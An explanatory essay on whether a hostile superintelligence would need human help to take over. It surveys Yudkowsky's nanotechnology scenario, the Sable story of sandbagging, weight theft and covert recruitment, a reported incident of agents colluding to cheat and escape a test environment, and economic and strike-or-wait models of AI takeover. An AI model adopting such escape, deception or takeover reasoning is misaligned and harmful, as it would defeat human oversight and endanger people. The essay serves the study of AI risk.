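# Would a hostile superintelligence need human help?

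## What it means for a hostile AI to need people

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on chips that people make and electricity that people supply. Many researchers still take seriously the possibility that an AI far more capable than any person might turn against humanity and win, but they disagree about how much of such a plan it could carry out alone. Some think it would need little more than a few errands from strangers, while others think it would depend on human industry for decades. This matters in practice because people could withhold whatever a hostile AI still needed from them, or at least watch for attempts to get it.

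### Superintelligence, misalignment and takeover

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every kind of thinking. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of this definition in his 1990s paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, which included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. Social skills matter here because an AI without them would find few human helpers, even if it were brilliant at physics. The definition covers only thinking, so an AI could meet it without controlling any robots.

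A misaligned AI has goals that conflict with what people want. It may harm people without wishing them ill, and the conflict can be mundane. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. That agent was misaligned but harmless. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety measures may still keep a misaligned system under control. A hostile AI is a misaligned AI that acts against people, either as an end in itself or as a means to something else.

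A takeover means that an AI gains control over the future and people cannot take that control back, whether or not they survive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it, so dependence on machines alone would not qualify.

Ryan Greenblatt uses a narrower definition of takeover in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He excludes cases in which AIs acquire their power by paying people or trading with them and largely keep their side of the deals. An AI that bought all the help it needed, honoured its bargains and ended up with everything would not have taken over by his definition, though it would have by the broader one, provided nobody could undo the result.

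Greenblatt also distinguishes takeover from extinction. In what he calls low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, he guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of the people now living would die in expectation, and that the chance of literal extinction would be around 25%. His extinction estimate is well below 100% in large part because he guesses there is a roughly 85% chance that the AIs would care at least slightly about keeping people alive. One reader who shared many of his intuitions put that chance at no more than 10 to 15%, which would make extinction considerably more likely.

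### Harm as a means

An AI could be hostile without hating anyone. The usual argument for this is instrumental convergence, the thesis that an agent which pursues a goal single-mindedly enough will tend to gather resources, preserve itself and resist interference, because these things help with almost any goal. An AI whose only purpose is to prove theorems would benefit from having more computers and from staying switched on. People own the computers and can switch it off, so acting against them could help it prove theorems. In line with this view, Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction as a by-product of the AIs' industrial expansion at about 15%, and the chance of extinction because AIs actively want people dead, or want to do something to them that amounts to killing, at about 4%.

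In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales breaks the argument into steps that can be doubted separately. First, some AI systems will choose actions because they promote a goal, either because developers find such systems useful or because training happens to produce them. Power, meaning whatever helps many different agents pursue many different objectives, will be useful to these systems, and they may not stop at a modest amount, since more money or technology usually helps more. Finally, nobody has solved the technical problem of making sure that the systems' goals include respect for human flourishing. Bales is not convinced by the argument. He guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because he doubts some of the steps and partly because he expects people to act against the risk.

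There is some evidence for this argument from real systems. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 empirical studies of traits such as strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence rather than a probability. Those studies covered systems available up to mid-2025, and there is now a more direct case. In August 2026 researchers from Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, investigated an incident at OpenAI in which more than 1,200 agents faced test tasks that had no legitimate solution. The agents set up a message board to coordinate their cheating, and hundreds of them broke out of the test environment and attacked the infrastructure of another company, Hugging Face. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, remarked on how much effort the agents put into getting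 generally useful things, such as better internet access, without any particular explanation of how these would help them cheat. Instrumental convergence predicts this pattern, although the agents were only trying to pass a test.

### What the plan is for

None of this settles what a hostile AI would be trying to bring about, and the amount of help it needs turns on that.

The least demanding aim for a hostile AI is to cause mass harm without regard for its own survival. Such an AI would not need power stations or chip factories once the harm was done. An essay from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, likens the extreme case to murder-suicide. It adds that an AI without long-term goals has less reason to seek power, so instrumental convergence does little to suggest an AI would have this aim. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that people could still lose control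 through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it.

Extinction would require more than mass harm. A 2025 study by RAND, an American research organisation, listed four requirements for an AI to pose a true extinction threat, according to the technology news site The Sociable. One was the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers. In the study's pandemic scenario, for instance, the AI would have to keep acting after the pandemic to reach isolated communities. An AI that stopped running when the power grid failed could do enormous damage but would fail to reach them.

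Lasting control over living people is a different undertaking, and Bales distinguishes three forms of it. In domination, AI systems exercise illegitimate power over people; in incapacitation, people lose the capacity to build flourishing lives; and in disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over the shape of civilisation. An AI that relied on people to run the grid could plausibly achieve domination and disenfranchisement, though it would have a reason to keep its workers fed and healthy. In January 2026, Cotra wrote in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that AI systems could plausibly keep robust control of the world while still depending on people for key physical tasks.

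The most demanding aim for a hostile AI is to survive in a world without people. It would have to be self-sufficient, meaning that AI systems, with their machines and industry, could maintain and copy themselves if every human died. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, an essay posted on an online forum, similarly argues that an AI would need robotic infrastructure that works independently of humans to rule a world without them. According to the essay, an AI without robots could still kill everyone and itself, or rule by enslaving people.

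### What counts as help

A superintelligence would perhaps need people least for information, since they have written so much down and it could infer a good deal more. But it could not simply read tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that workers have not written down. AI Impacts gives the example of chip-making, where engineers pass on much of their expertise through apprenticeship and other organisations have struggled to copy it. A superintelligence also could not look up the results of experiments that nobody has run.

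A hostile AI would depend less on people if it needed them only for single tasks, such as accepting a delivery or switching on a machine. Its plan might require very few such people, each only briefly.

Keeping power and chips supplied takes continuous labour. Power plants have many parts that break, someone has to make the replacements, and the chips themselves wear out. Cotra traces the supply chain from the data centre back through the lithography machines that etch chips and the factories that make silicon wafers to the specialised mines that yield pure enough quartz. A handful of recruits could not do all this work, whatever they believed about their employer.

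Authority covers legal standing, votes and command. AI systems already have a little of it, such as authorisation to execute code, start financial transactions or open accounts, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "permissions". The essay on robotic infrastructure imagines an AI that secretly rules a country through human puppets, for example as adviser to a politician who wins elections. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a future in which people give machines authority openly, without being tricked. The machines first advise politicians who all but promise to follow the advice, and later some countries grant them legal rights and let them stand for office. Nobody sets out to kill anyone, but farming becomes less profitable than covering the land with solar panels, people no longer have the votes or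 the money to object, and most of those who remain starve.

### Who the helpers would be

People who help a hostile AI also differ in what they know and why they help. An unwitting helper does a task for an AI without knowing whom or what the task serves. A willing helper knowingly works for a hostile AI for money, belief or advantage, and a coerced helper does so under threat. These differences affect the AI's chances because an unwitting helper has no particular reason to call the police, while the other two know there is something to report.

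Some helpers are hard to classify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions several reasons why a person might help an AI escape human control: malice, a belief that people should have less control over AI, or an emotional attachment that makes the restrictions seem wrong. How common these motives are is very uncertain. Someone who lifts an AI's restrictions out of sympathy, without knowing that it is hostile, is an unwitting helper even though they know an AI is involved.

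A hostile AI can need people, in the sense that it would fail without their work, and still not need to recruit them. If it ran on electricity and chips produced as they are today, it would depend on the staff of power stations and chip plants, even though it had never given them any instructions. It would only have to avoid interrupting the work they already do.

### Different questions under one heading

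The table sets the aims against the kinds of help. The entries are rough, and several of them are themselves in dispute.

| Aim | Information | Hands for single tasks | Labour for power and chips | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass harm, with the AI indifferent to its own survival | Perhaps, if the plan rests on untested science | Perhaps a few people, briefly | Only until the harm is done | Only if people command the means |
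| Lasting control over living people | Some, but people remain to supply it | Yes, and people remain to supply them | Yes, until machines can replace it | Yes, since control largely consists of it |
| A world without people in which the AI carries on | Yes, and all of it before people die | Until robots can do the tasks | Until the AI is self-sufficient | Perhaps, on the way there |

Writers who seem to contradict one another often have different kinds of human help or different AI goals in mind. The AI Impacts essay's claim that murdering all humans would be suicide for the AI is about labour, and it assumes an AI that means to carry on afterwards. It doesn't apply to an AI that would be content to rule. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, is usually on the other side of this argument, but the scenario that the essay on robotic infrastructure attributes to him involves a different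 kind of help. In that scenario, the AI designs a new technology and has outsiders make the first pieces to order, so it needs human hands for single tasks. Whether it could then do without people depends on whether the new technology could do the work of the grid and the chip plants, which is where the two sides really disagree.

One camp, whose best-known member is Yudkowsky, holds that a hostile AI would need only brief help from people who do not know whom they are working for. A second holds that an AI that killed everyone before proving it could sustain itself would probably doom itself. A third holds that an AI would need people, possibly for a long time, but could easily get them. Estimates of how long the need would last also differ widely. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a conversation between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra says she thinks self-sufficient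 AI is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it might never happen.

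## The view that brief, unknowing help would be enough

Yudkowsky has described much the same plan for almost two decades, in which a superintelligence uses people for one errand at the start and no longer needs them once it has what they make. Yudkowsky (2008) set out the early version in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter of an Oxford University Press book on global catastrophes. The AI learns enough about how proteins fold to design molecules that each do a particular job. It emails the designs to laboratories that make such molecules to order, and it finds at least one person on the internet whom it can pay, blackmail or fool into mixing the deliveries. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine that takes instructions from outside. The AI uses that machine to build a better one, and so on until it has molecular nanotechnology, meaning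 self-copying machines built to exact designs at the scale of molecules. Yudkowsky imagined this might take about a week after the AI solved protein folding.

Yudkowsky repeated the plan in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will kill everyone. In this version, the AI uses bribery or persuasion instead of blackmail. Its helper "has no idea they're dealing with an AGI", and so is unwitting even if the job seems odd to them. Yudkowsky also describes the end in more detail. The machines run on sunlight, build copies of themselves from elements in the air, spread around the world and kill everyone at the same moment, so people don't learn of the conflict in time to fight back.

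A listener to the podcast Bankless objected that the AI in such stories still relies on people, and called this a huge hole in the argument. In the show's question-and-answer session, Yudkowsky replied that getting people to do things is probably the fastest way for an AI to acquire its first physical tools, though maybe not the only way. He said the AI would have reason to stop working through people, who are "glacially slow" by its standards, and could do so once it had its own tiny factories. One of the hosts then asked whether this depended on an advance in robotics, and Yudkowsky said it depended only on the AI being able to invent the technology. He therefore agrees with his critics that the AI would need people, but disagrees about how long.

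### The claim about channels

The plan is an example of Yudkowsky's more general claim in *AGI Ruin* that a mind with enough cognitive power and "any medium-bandwidth channel of causal influence" would not find it difficult to gain overwhelming capabilities that don't depend on human infrastructure. A channel is any route by which the AI's output can change something outside the computer, and its bandwidth is how much can pass along it in a given time. An internet connection would count. Elsewhere in the list, he suggests that a much narrower channel, producing outputs that people look at, would probably be enough for a system far smarter than its readers.

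He also gives several ways the danger could begin. Someone might authorise an AI to build nanotechnology, or the AI might get onto the internet without permission and pay a person to put the ingredients together. It might instead use hacked computers to build something smarter than itself, or operate the people it talks to like machinery.

This claim is hard to test. Yudkowsky does not say what counts as medium bandwidth or enough cognitive power. Today's agents often have internet access and none has become independent of human infrastructure, but he would expect that of systems with too little cognitive power. If a much cleverer system also failed, a defender could reply that it had not been clever enough. The claim needs an independent account of what a superintelligence could do with an ordinary connection, and the nanotechnology scenario is meant to provide one.

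### Four premises

The scenario works only if the AI can design the technology by thinking and buy the parts remotely, one unwitting helper is enough to put them together, and the product can build its own successors.

Yudkowsky recalls that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could solve protein folding without planet-sized computers. He says this objection has become less common since AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. That is a fair answer to doubts about protein folding, but AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. The AI in the scenario would have to design many new molecules that worked together as a machine, which is much harder.

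Yudkowsky makes a fuller case with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that evolution is a poor designer because it mostly keeps small changes that help straight away and cannot start again. For example, the giraffe's nerve from brain to throat runs all the way down the neck, loops around the aorta and comes back up, covering about fifteen feet. Proteins mostly hold their shape through weak forces, which makes them easy to evolve but far weaker than diamond or steel. An engineer who could plan ahead would not face these limits. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Rob Freitas's 1998 design for an artificial red blood cell, which in theory would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as a real one of the same volume. They accept that his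 exact design might not work.

All this suggests that technology could do much better than biology, but it does not show that a mind could design such technology by thought alone. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the engineering "seems mostly like a cognitive challenge" and that they do not expect the testing phase to be very long. This is their best guess, and it allows for some testing. In the email scenario, however, the first product has to work without any testing, and whether such a one-shot design is possible is much disputed.

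The premise about buying parts describes ordinary commerce, since firms already make molecules from customers' designs. Governments could also change this practice fairly easily. Yudkowsky and Soares mention in *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* that governments could require DNA synthesis laboratories to check that they are not making anything known to be dangerous. Such a rule might not stop the AI in the scenario, because it would be ordering something new. But suppliers could also ask who the customer is and what the order is for.

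Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* that an AI could get help by paying, blackmailing, tricking or simply asking people, and they compare it to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. They think a superintelligence might need only "a couple of assistants with access to a biolab". This is slightly more help than in the 2022 scenario, where one person with a beaker is enough. Getting the job done correctly may be harder than finding somebody to do it, because laboratory work relies heavily on tacit knowledge, which an amateur would lack. A trained assistant would have it, but might also be more likely to wonder what the work was for.

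Given the premise about successors, a small errand would be enough to make the superintelligence independent of human help. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that something like the required product already exists in algae. These are solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, and they can double in number in less than a day. Their ribosomes assemble whatever proteins the genetic instructions specify. In *Nanosystems* (1992), the engineer Eric Drexler calculated that sturdier artificial machines could double every hour.

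The helper would have to make very little because the machines would copy themselves. A machine the size of one of these algae weighs about a trillionth of a gram, so it would take about 60 doublings to turn one into a tonne of machines. That would take about two and a half days at Drexler's rate, or two months at one doubling a day, if nothing ran short. But a tonne of algae would not replace the grid or the chip plants. Yudkowsky and Soares say that machines like Drexler's could join together to build large structures, including power plants. They add that the first smarter-than-human AIs might not be able to build such machines, even if they are possible in principle.

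### A lower bound

Yudkowsky calls the scenario a "lower-bound model" of how a sufficiently powerful intelligence would kill everyone. He reasons that if a human can think of one way to do it, a superintelligence can do at least as well, and would probably find a better way that nobody has thought of. In his 2008 chapter he noted that a mind running a million times faster than his own would do more than 19,000 years of thinking in a week, and supposed that, given that long, he might come up with a better plan himself. He is not predicting that a superintelligence would actually use proteins and a beaker.

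But a plan can set a lower bound on the help needed only if it would work, and this one would work only if all four premises were true. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the others, the plan would have about a 41% chance of working. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a scenario can be much less likely than its individual steps, even when none of them looks absurd.

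Yudkowsky can answer that the general claim needs only one route to work, and that there are many. He and Soares argue this in *Why did you pick this setup?*, where they say that an endpoint is predictable when almost all pathways lead to it. The answer is reasonable, but it means that those other routes have to support the general claim. They may also share a weakness, because many of the fast routes would be slow if nobody, however clever, could develop radically new technology without long experiments.

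If one of the premises fails, the consequence depends on which one. If the design needs experiments, the AI needs laboratories and people to staff them, perhaps for years, so the help is no longer brief. If suppliers refuse the order, it has to recruit someone inside a laboratory or acquire a laboratory itself. If a single helper cannot do the assembly, it needs a team, whose members may tell each other what they know. In all these cases the AI needs more help than Yudkowsky supposed, but it could still try to get that help without revealing what it was for.

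It would weaken his argument more if the premise about successors were false. The AI might then have a weapon, but it would still run on power stations and chips that people maintain. AI Impacts argues that killing everyone would probably doom such an AI as well.

### How the 2025 book uses people

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains a takeover story in which the AI needs far more help than this, and for much longer. A company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable and runs it for 16 hours on 200,000 GPUs to solve hard mathematical problems. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Sable has no direct access to the internet and gets out through its own developers. It knows that Galvanic will adjust the model afterwards to reinforce whatever thinking solved the problems, so it repeats the thoughts that it wants future versions to have. It also holds back a proof of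 the Riemann hypothesis, then unsolved, to avoid attracting attention. The engineers are pleased with the results and, unaware that they are helping Sable, do their ordinary jobs by reinforcing the thoughts and releasing the model to customers.

Once customers are running it, Sable steals a copy of its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, and obtains 2,000 GPUs by means such as theft, fraud or blackmail. Over the following months it befriends isolated people, takes remote jobs under false identities, gives sophisticated tools to criminal organisations, bribes researchers and funds laboratories. A human intermediary sets up advanced robots for it in a remote barn. Most of these people do not know whom they are working for. Some know they are dealing with an AI but still count as unwitting helpers, such as the people the blogger Scott Alexander mentions in his *Book Review* of *If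 Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, who think Sable is their AI boyfriend and want to prove their love.

Sable arranges a slower pandemic at this stage rather than trying to kill everyone, because, as Alexander explains, it could not survive once the power failed and nobody maintained the data centres. The pandemic starts with a researcher who says he was trying to make a beneficial virus. People then devote every GPU in the world to running a smaller version of Sable, because it can design treatments, and they let AI and robots take over the jobs of the dead. After six months a tenth of humanity has died. The survivors keep running the infrastructure alongside a growing number of androids, and Sable can choose whom to save.

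Sable stops needing people three years after leaving the laboratory. By then it understands its own workings well enough to make itself smarter without changing its goals, and it quickly becomes a superintelligence. After about a week of experiments, it has molecular factories that outperform anything in biology, followed by self-replicating machines. In Alexander's summary, Sable no longer needs people once it has either nanotechnology or enough automated factories and android workers. It may then kill the remaining people deliberately, or they may die because its industry has boiled the oceans.

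The help in this story lasts three years and eventually involves much of the world economy. This is consistent with the email scenario, because Sable is not a superintelligence for most of the plot and Yudkowsky's claim about channels concerns much more powerful minds. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, he and Soares say they chose an especially slow and comprehensible scenario. They write that the story could have jumped from the overnight run to the final stage if Galvanic had told Sable to improve itself as much as possible. In their supplement on nanotechnology, they say they deliberately kept atomically precise manufacturing out of the takeover because they think humanity would lose even without it.

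So the book makes a more modest claim than the email scenario does, that unknowing help would be enough even if the AI needed a lot of it. This is easier to believe, since the takeover no longer depends on a new technology working the first time. But it gives people three years to notice, and Sable has to avoid discovery by engineers, bribed researchers, criminals and rival companies.

Alexander dislikes the story for other reasons. Its plot relies on a technique that makes Sable much smarter when it runs on more chips at once, and he suspects the authors introduced it to make one AI dangerous overnight. He also finds the hacking and the bioweapon unnecessary, because he expects people to hand over the economy without them. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a set of notes on a video retelling, partly answers the complaint about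 the technique. The video replaces it with many separate copies of something closer to a current language model, and its makers think more capable versions of existing technology might be enough to create the danger.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe the plot as one arbitrary route among many and say their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* they call the final technologies speculative, and say it is easier to predict that a superintelligence would get close to the physical limits. The plot therefore illustrates their argument without adding evidence for it, and finding fault with Sable's methods does not refute that argument.

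### Keeping control of what the helper builds

One objection is that even if the helper in the email scenario does everything correctly, the AI would lose control of the result. A machine the size of a bacterium has no room for a superintelligent mind, so the AI would have to direct it from somewhere else, and the helper would have to connect the new factory to the internet as well as mix its ingredients. On this view, people would also notice the strange factory and destroy it long before it could replace the power grid. The AI could not simply retreat to hacked home computers, which are a poor substitute for a data centre.

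The point about size is weaker than it looks. A ribosome has no mind either, and it follows genetic instructions well enough to build a giraffe. The AI's first machines would only have to carry out a programme, which could be built into their design or sent to them later. If it is built in, the AI cannot correct its mistakes, so it matters even more that everything is right the first time. If it is sent later, somebody has to set up a link to the machines. In 2008 Yudkowsky suggested a speaker attached to the beaker, which would give the helper slightly more to do. His 2022 version does not mention a link.

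An AI would find the things it builds harder to control if they could think. Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, has this problem. It puts off redesigning itself because it might not be able to preserve its goals. When it wants a specialist in biomedicine, it builds a narrow version of itself, "lobotomized so as to follow orders", according to a passage of the book quoted by AI in Context. An AI could avoid the problem for a while by building only simple machines.

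Whether people would notice in time depends mostly on speed. If the machines doubled every hour, people might have only days to react. If each generation needed new designs and tests, people might have months, and a growing factory would be difficult to hide. Defenders of the scenario reply that the machines could spread too far for anyone to suppress them, and that the AI could move its own mind onto them. Another reply is that the AI could release something that spread quietly and struck later without further instructions. The AI wouldn't have to control such a weapon, but the weapon wouldn't replace the grid, so an AI that wanted to survive would still be in trouble. Some people who offer these replies admit that they leave a lot unexplained.

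A more convincing reply is that the AI need not hide a factory. It could cooperate with people and let them build robots and automated plants for it until it judged itself self-sufficient enough to stop pretending. People would know that they were working with an AI but not what it wanted. This makes discovery less likely, but the AI would need help for much longer unless growth is very fast. Yudkowsky and Soares expect very fast growth. In their online answers on the book's sixth chapter, they say that with computers the hard part is solving a problem at all, and that volume and speed come soon after. That is fair for software, which anyone can copy in seconds. For power stations and chip plants to grow as quickly, the AI would again need machines that can build their own successors.

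## The view that killing people would doom the AI

If an AI had machines that could copy themselves, it could kill everyone and keep operating. Without them, it would be left with power stations with no operators and chip plants with no engineers. The AI Impacts essay *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* is about an AI without such machines (TAI stands for transformative AI). It starts from a line in *AGI Ruin* about everybody on Earth falling over dead within the same second. People would certainly lose such a conflict, but the AI could lose too.

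### An untested replacement

Data centre GPUs last about five to seven years, according to AI Impacts. Only a few firms, scattered around the world, can carry out each step of making new ones. An AI that killed everyone would have power only until something important in the grid broke, and chips only until the existing ones wore out.

AI Impacts accepts that a superintelligence might work out how to run the grid and make chips without human help, but argues that it couldn't be confident without trying, and that killing everyone first would mean risking its future on skills it had never used. Good robots would reduce the risk without removing it, because a capable body isn't enough for skilled work. Most people have the hands for a skilled trade and still find it hard to learn.

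The AI could practise first, but AI Impacts replies that people would probably notice. An AI making semiconductors or running its own grid is much easier to detect than one lying about its goals. But people might see the practice and welcome it. Cotra expects AI companies and chip makers to race to automate their own work as soon as AIs can do it, because that would be faster and cheaper. The AI Impacts essay mentions that people might ask an AI to show that it can rebuild itself, for instance by designing space probes that copy themselves, and calls this an obviously dangerous request. Asking an AI to run a chip plant sounds much more ordinary, and would give it some of the same practice.

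Another objection is that the AI could enslave or persuade the people with the right skills until it had learned from them. AI Impacts answers that the AI would need all the relevant people worldwide, which is harder than winning over a small group of its own choosing. But these people already do the work for wages, so an AI willing to wait would not have to persuade them. It would still have to keep them alive, as the essay argues.

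The argument is therefore about the order of events. Even Cotra, who expects self-sufficient AI soon, agrees that AIs would have to become self-sufficient before killing everyone, or they would die out too. One reader of *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* objected that an AI able to kill everyone in an instant must already be independent of humans, and that such a capable planner would be unlikely to make so obvious a mistake. The objection defends Yudkowsky's picture by accepting the essay's order of events. It leaves open how long the AI would have to wait and how confident it would have to be.

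### How sure the AI would have to be

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes commented on the AI Impacts essay that an AI seeking power would obviously need people for more than zero days, and that the interesting question is how many. He thought the essay did little to answer this because it showed no attempt to "think from the AI's perspective", as someone who had these problems and really wanted to solve them would. As a result, he said, it missed obvious ways to reduce the difficulties and so overstated them.

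He did not list any, but other people have. For example, the AI could attack before it was able to make chips, as long as it was confident that it would be able to make them by the time its supply ran out. If everyone died, the AI would have the world's existing chips, fuel and spare parts to itself, and nobody else would be using electricity. Suppose it ran a tenth of the world's GPUs at a time, each GPU lasted five to seven years in use, and the others did not age in storage. The supply would then last 50 to 70 years. Chips do age somewhat in storage, but even half that time would be long enough for a great many experiments.

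Electricity is a more urgent problem. A grid has to match supply to demand every second, and losing most of its customers at once could itself shut down power stations. An AI that planned ahead could prepare a few data centres with their own power supply. It would also need some robots that could already do repairs, because it could not use a stockpile without them. Being able to rebuild later therefore greatly reduces what the AI would need beforehand, but does not eliminate it.

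The essay's point about tacit knowledge also looks weaker if the AI has decades to acquire it. Another reader of *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* thought a future AI could almost certainly recover any skill that people once had, provided it could see and handle things as well as they can. But the reader also expected the cheapest and quickest route to self-sufficiency to involve keeping some people around, possibly for several generations.

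### Whether cooperation would pay better

Some critics go further than AI Impacts and argue that an AI should want to cooperate with people whatever its goals are. People are very good at physical work and will do it for money or for a cause, and an advanced AI could offer both. The more useful it made itself, the more data centres and power stations they would build for it. On this view, even an AI that wanted to be free of people would become independent sooner by working with them. It might earn an income online and pay its own server bills, which would give it an interest in human society continuing.

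*The AI apocalypse myth*, a post on an online forum, describes AIs and people as living in symbiosis, and compares an AI exterminating humanity to people wiping out the mitochondria that power their own cells. According to the post, people can live without AIs but not the reverse, and rational AIs would see this and keep the peace.

Readers replied that even if an AI needed people at first, it might not always need them. One gave the example of Uber, which tried to develop driverless cars while it still depended on human drivers to earn money. The drivers kept working for Uber even as it tried to replace them. The post's author later agreed that AIs would eventually stop needing people, but expected this to take a long time and saw no reason why they would then kill people.

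### Trade, theft and taxes

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2026) models the case for cooperation mathematically. He assumes a superintelligence that puts no weight on human welfare and wants, for example, to make as many paperclips as possible. It needs zinc, which people own, so it can either buy it or steal it. It gains more by stealing unless people punish it, and they will do so only if punishing it leaves them better off than letting the theft go. If the threat of punishment is credible, the AI will buy the zinc instead of stealing it.

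Thompson then supposes that people lose their defences one at a time. First the AI becomes too strong to punish, though people can still escape to a rival AI that takes less. Then they have nowhere to go, and a single AI has permanent power over them. It can take all their zinc at once, after which they will produce much less, or it can tax them and leave them enough to have a reason to keep producing.

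Let A be what the AI gets in the first year by taking everything, B what it gets each year from taxes, and C what it can still take each year after it has ruined production. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be how much the AI values a tonne of zinc next year compared with a tonne today. Taxing is at least as good as stealing when

δ(A − C) ≥ A − B.

The right-hand side is what the AI gives up this year by taxing, and the left-hand side is what it gains by being patient. With made-up values of 10, 6 and 2 tonnes for A, B and C, the AI taxes if δ is at least 0.5, meaning it values a tonne of zinc next year at least half as much as a tonne this year. Thompson thinks a superintelligence would probably be patient enough, because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. He also warns that giving AIs only short-term goals, which some researchers have proposed as a safety measure, could make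 a powerful one more destructive.

In Thompson's last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People respond by producing barely enough to live on, so there is little to steal, and a fairly patient AI pays them in advance to produce more. He concludes that the AI would take everything only if people could not punish it, they could not leave, and it was impatient.

This usefully corrects the idea that a strong and selfish AI would automatically destroy everything it could reach. But a permanent ruler who taxes people as heavily as is profitable has taken over, so Thompson's optimism is only about how bad a takeover would be. The AI in his last case also cannot force people to work, although one would expect such an AI to coerce them.

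A larger problem is that Thompson's model assumes the AI can never replace the people. Suppose machines on the same land in the example above could produce 9 tonnes of zinc a year. The AI would then have a reason to build them and give up the 6 tonnes it collects in tax. Patience protects people from theft in the model, but it would also make the AI more willing to build the machines, because a patient AI would put more weight on the extra zinc they would produce in later years.

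Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI in his conclusion. He says it would have little reason to steal from people but might harm them as a side effect of its own projects, and that they could perhaps bribe it to do less harm. It is hard to see how a bribe would work if the AI already had, or could easily take, anything people could offer.

### When cooperation stops paying

Thompson thinks people would stay useful mainly because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. A superintelligence might be better than people at making zinc and still leave the job to them, because it could spend its time on more valuable work.

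Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, accepts the principle of comparative advantage but denies that it would keep people alive. In his example, two countries each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Trade cuts the work needed from 26 hours to 25 in the more productive country and from 50 hours to 45 in the other. Both gain, but the calculation holds only if both populations go on existing, and it leaves out whether the more productive country would gain more by taking the other's land. Horses lost their jobs when cars arrived because their work was not always worth the hay they ate. People also need food, land and energy, and an AI might have more profitable uses for those.

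Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, works out when this would happen. In his model, people and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources, and the AI cares nothing for people. People need some share of the resources to keep working and some share to be as well off as they were before AI. If the AI loses nothing by fighting, a division can leave both sides better off only when the larger of these two shares is smaller than the fraction of its output the AI would lose without people. For example, if people needed 30% of the resources, the AI would have to lose more than 30% of its output without them.

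This condition depends on how replaceable people are, not on how intelligent the AI is. A brilliant AI that depended on human engineers could still be a good partner, and a much less intelligent one that didn't need them might be a bad one. Once an AI is fully independent, people can regain their old standard of living only if they are able to do it enough damage. With the same 30%, they would have to be able to destroy more than 30% of everything it could produce. Mohseni assumes that AIs will become more independent as they become more capable, but he allows that people might keep finding new tasks, in which case AIs might not stop depending on them.

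An AI might also stop cooperating before it was fully independent. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, and that killing them might be easier than watching them forever. He expects an AI to stop trading with people once it can turn their atoms into better trading partners. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that an AI would gain almost nothing by killing people. He guessed that it would add between a billionth and a trillionth to the AI's eventual resources, so even a very slight preference for keeping people alive could outweigh that gain. He still put the chance of billions of deaths at about 50% if AI took over, partly because killing people might be the easiest way for an AI to win a fight already under way.

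Christiano's point applies to an AI that has already won and can expect to gain the resources of space. It is less reassuring about the years before that, when the AI is still vulnerable and people can see its power growing. Mohseni notes that a party whose power is rising cannot credibly promise to keep to today's terms once it is stronger. People who understood this might shut the AI down while they still could, and an AI that expected this would have a reason to act first.

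### Striking now or waiting

A simple calculation shows how these pressures pull against each other. Suppose an AI cares only about gaining lasting control of a world without people. If it kills everyone now, it has a chance s of rebuilding what it needs without them. It can instead wait T years until it is self-sufficient, but each year there is a chance d that people will stop it or that another AI will overtake it. Its chance of getting through one year is 1 − d, and its chance of getting through all of them is (1 − d)^T. Striking now beats waiting when

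s > (1 − d)^T.

Suppose s is 0.3 and T is 10 years. If d is 0.10, the AI has about a 0.35 chance of lasting until it is self-sufficient, so it should wait. If d is 0.15, that chance falls to 0.20, so it should strike. The options are equally good when d is a little over 0.11. A small change in the AI's estimate of d can therefore reverse its decision, even though an immediate attack would probably end in its own death.

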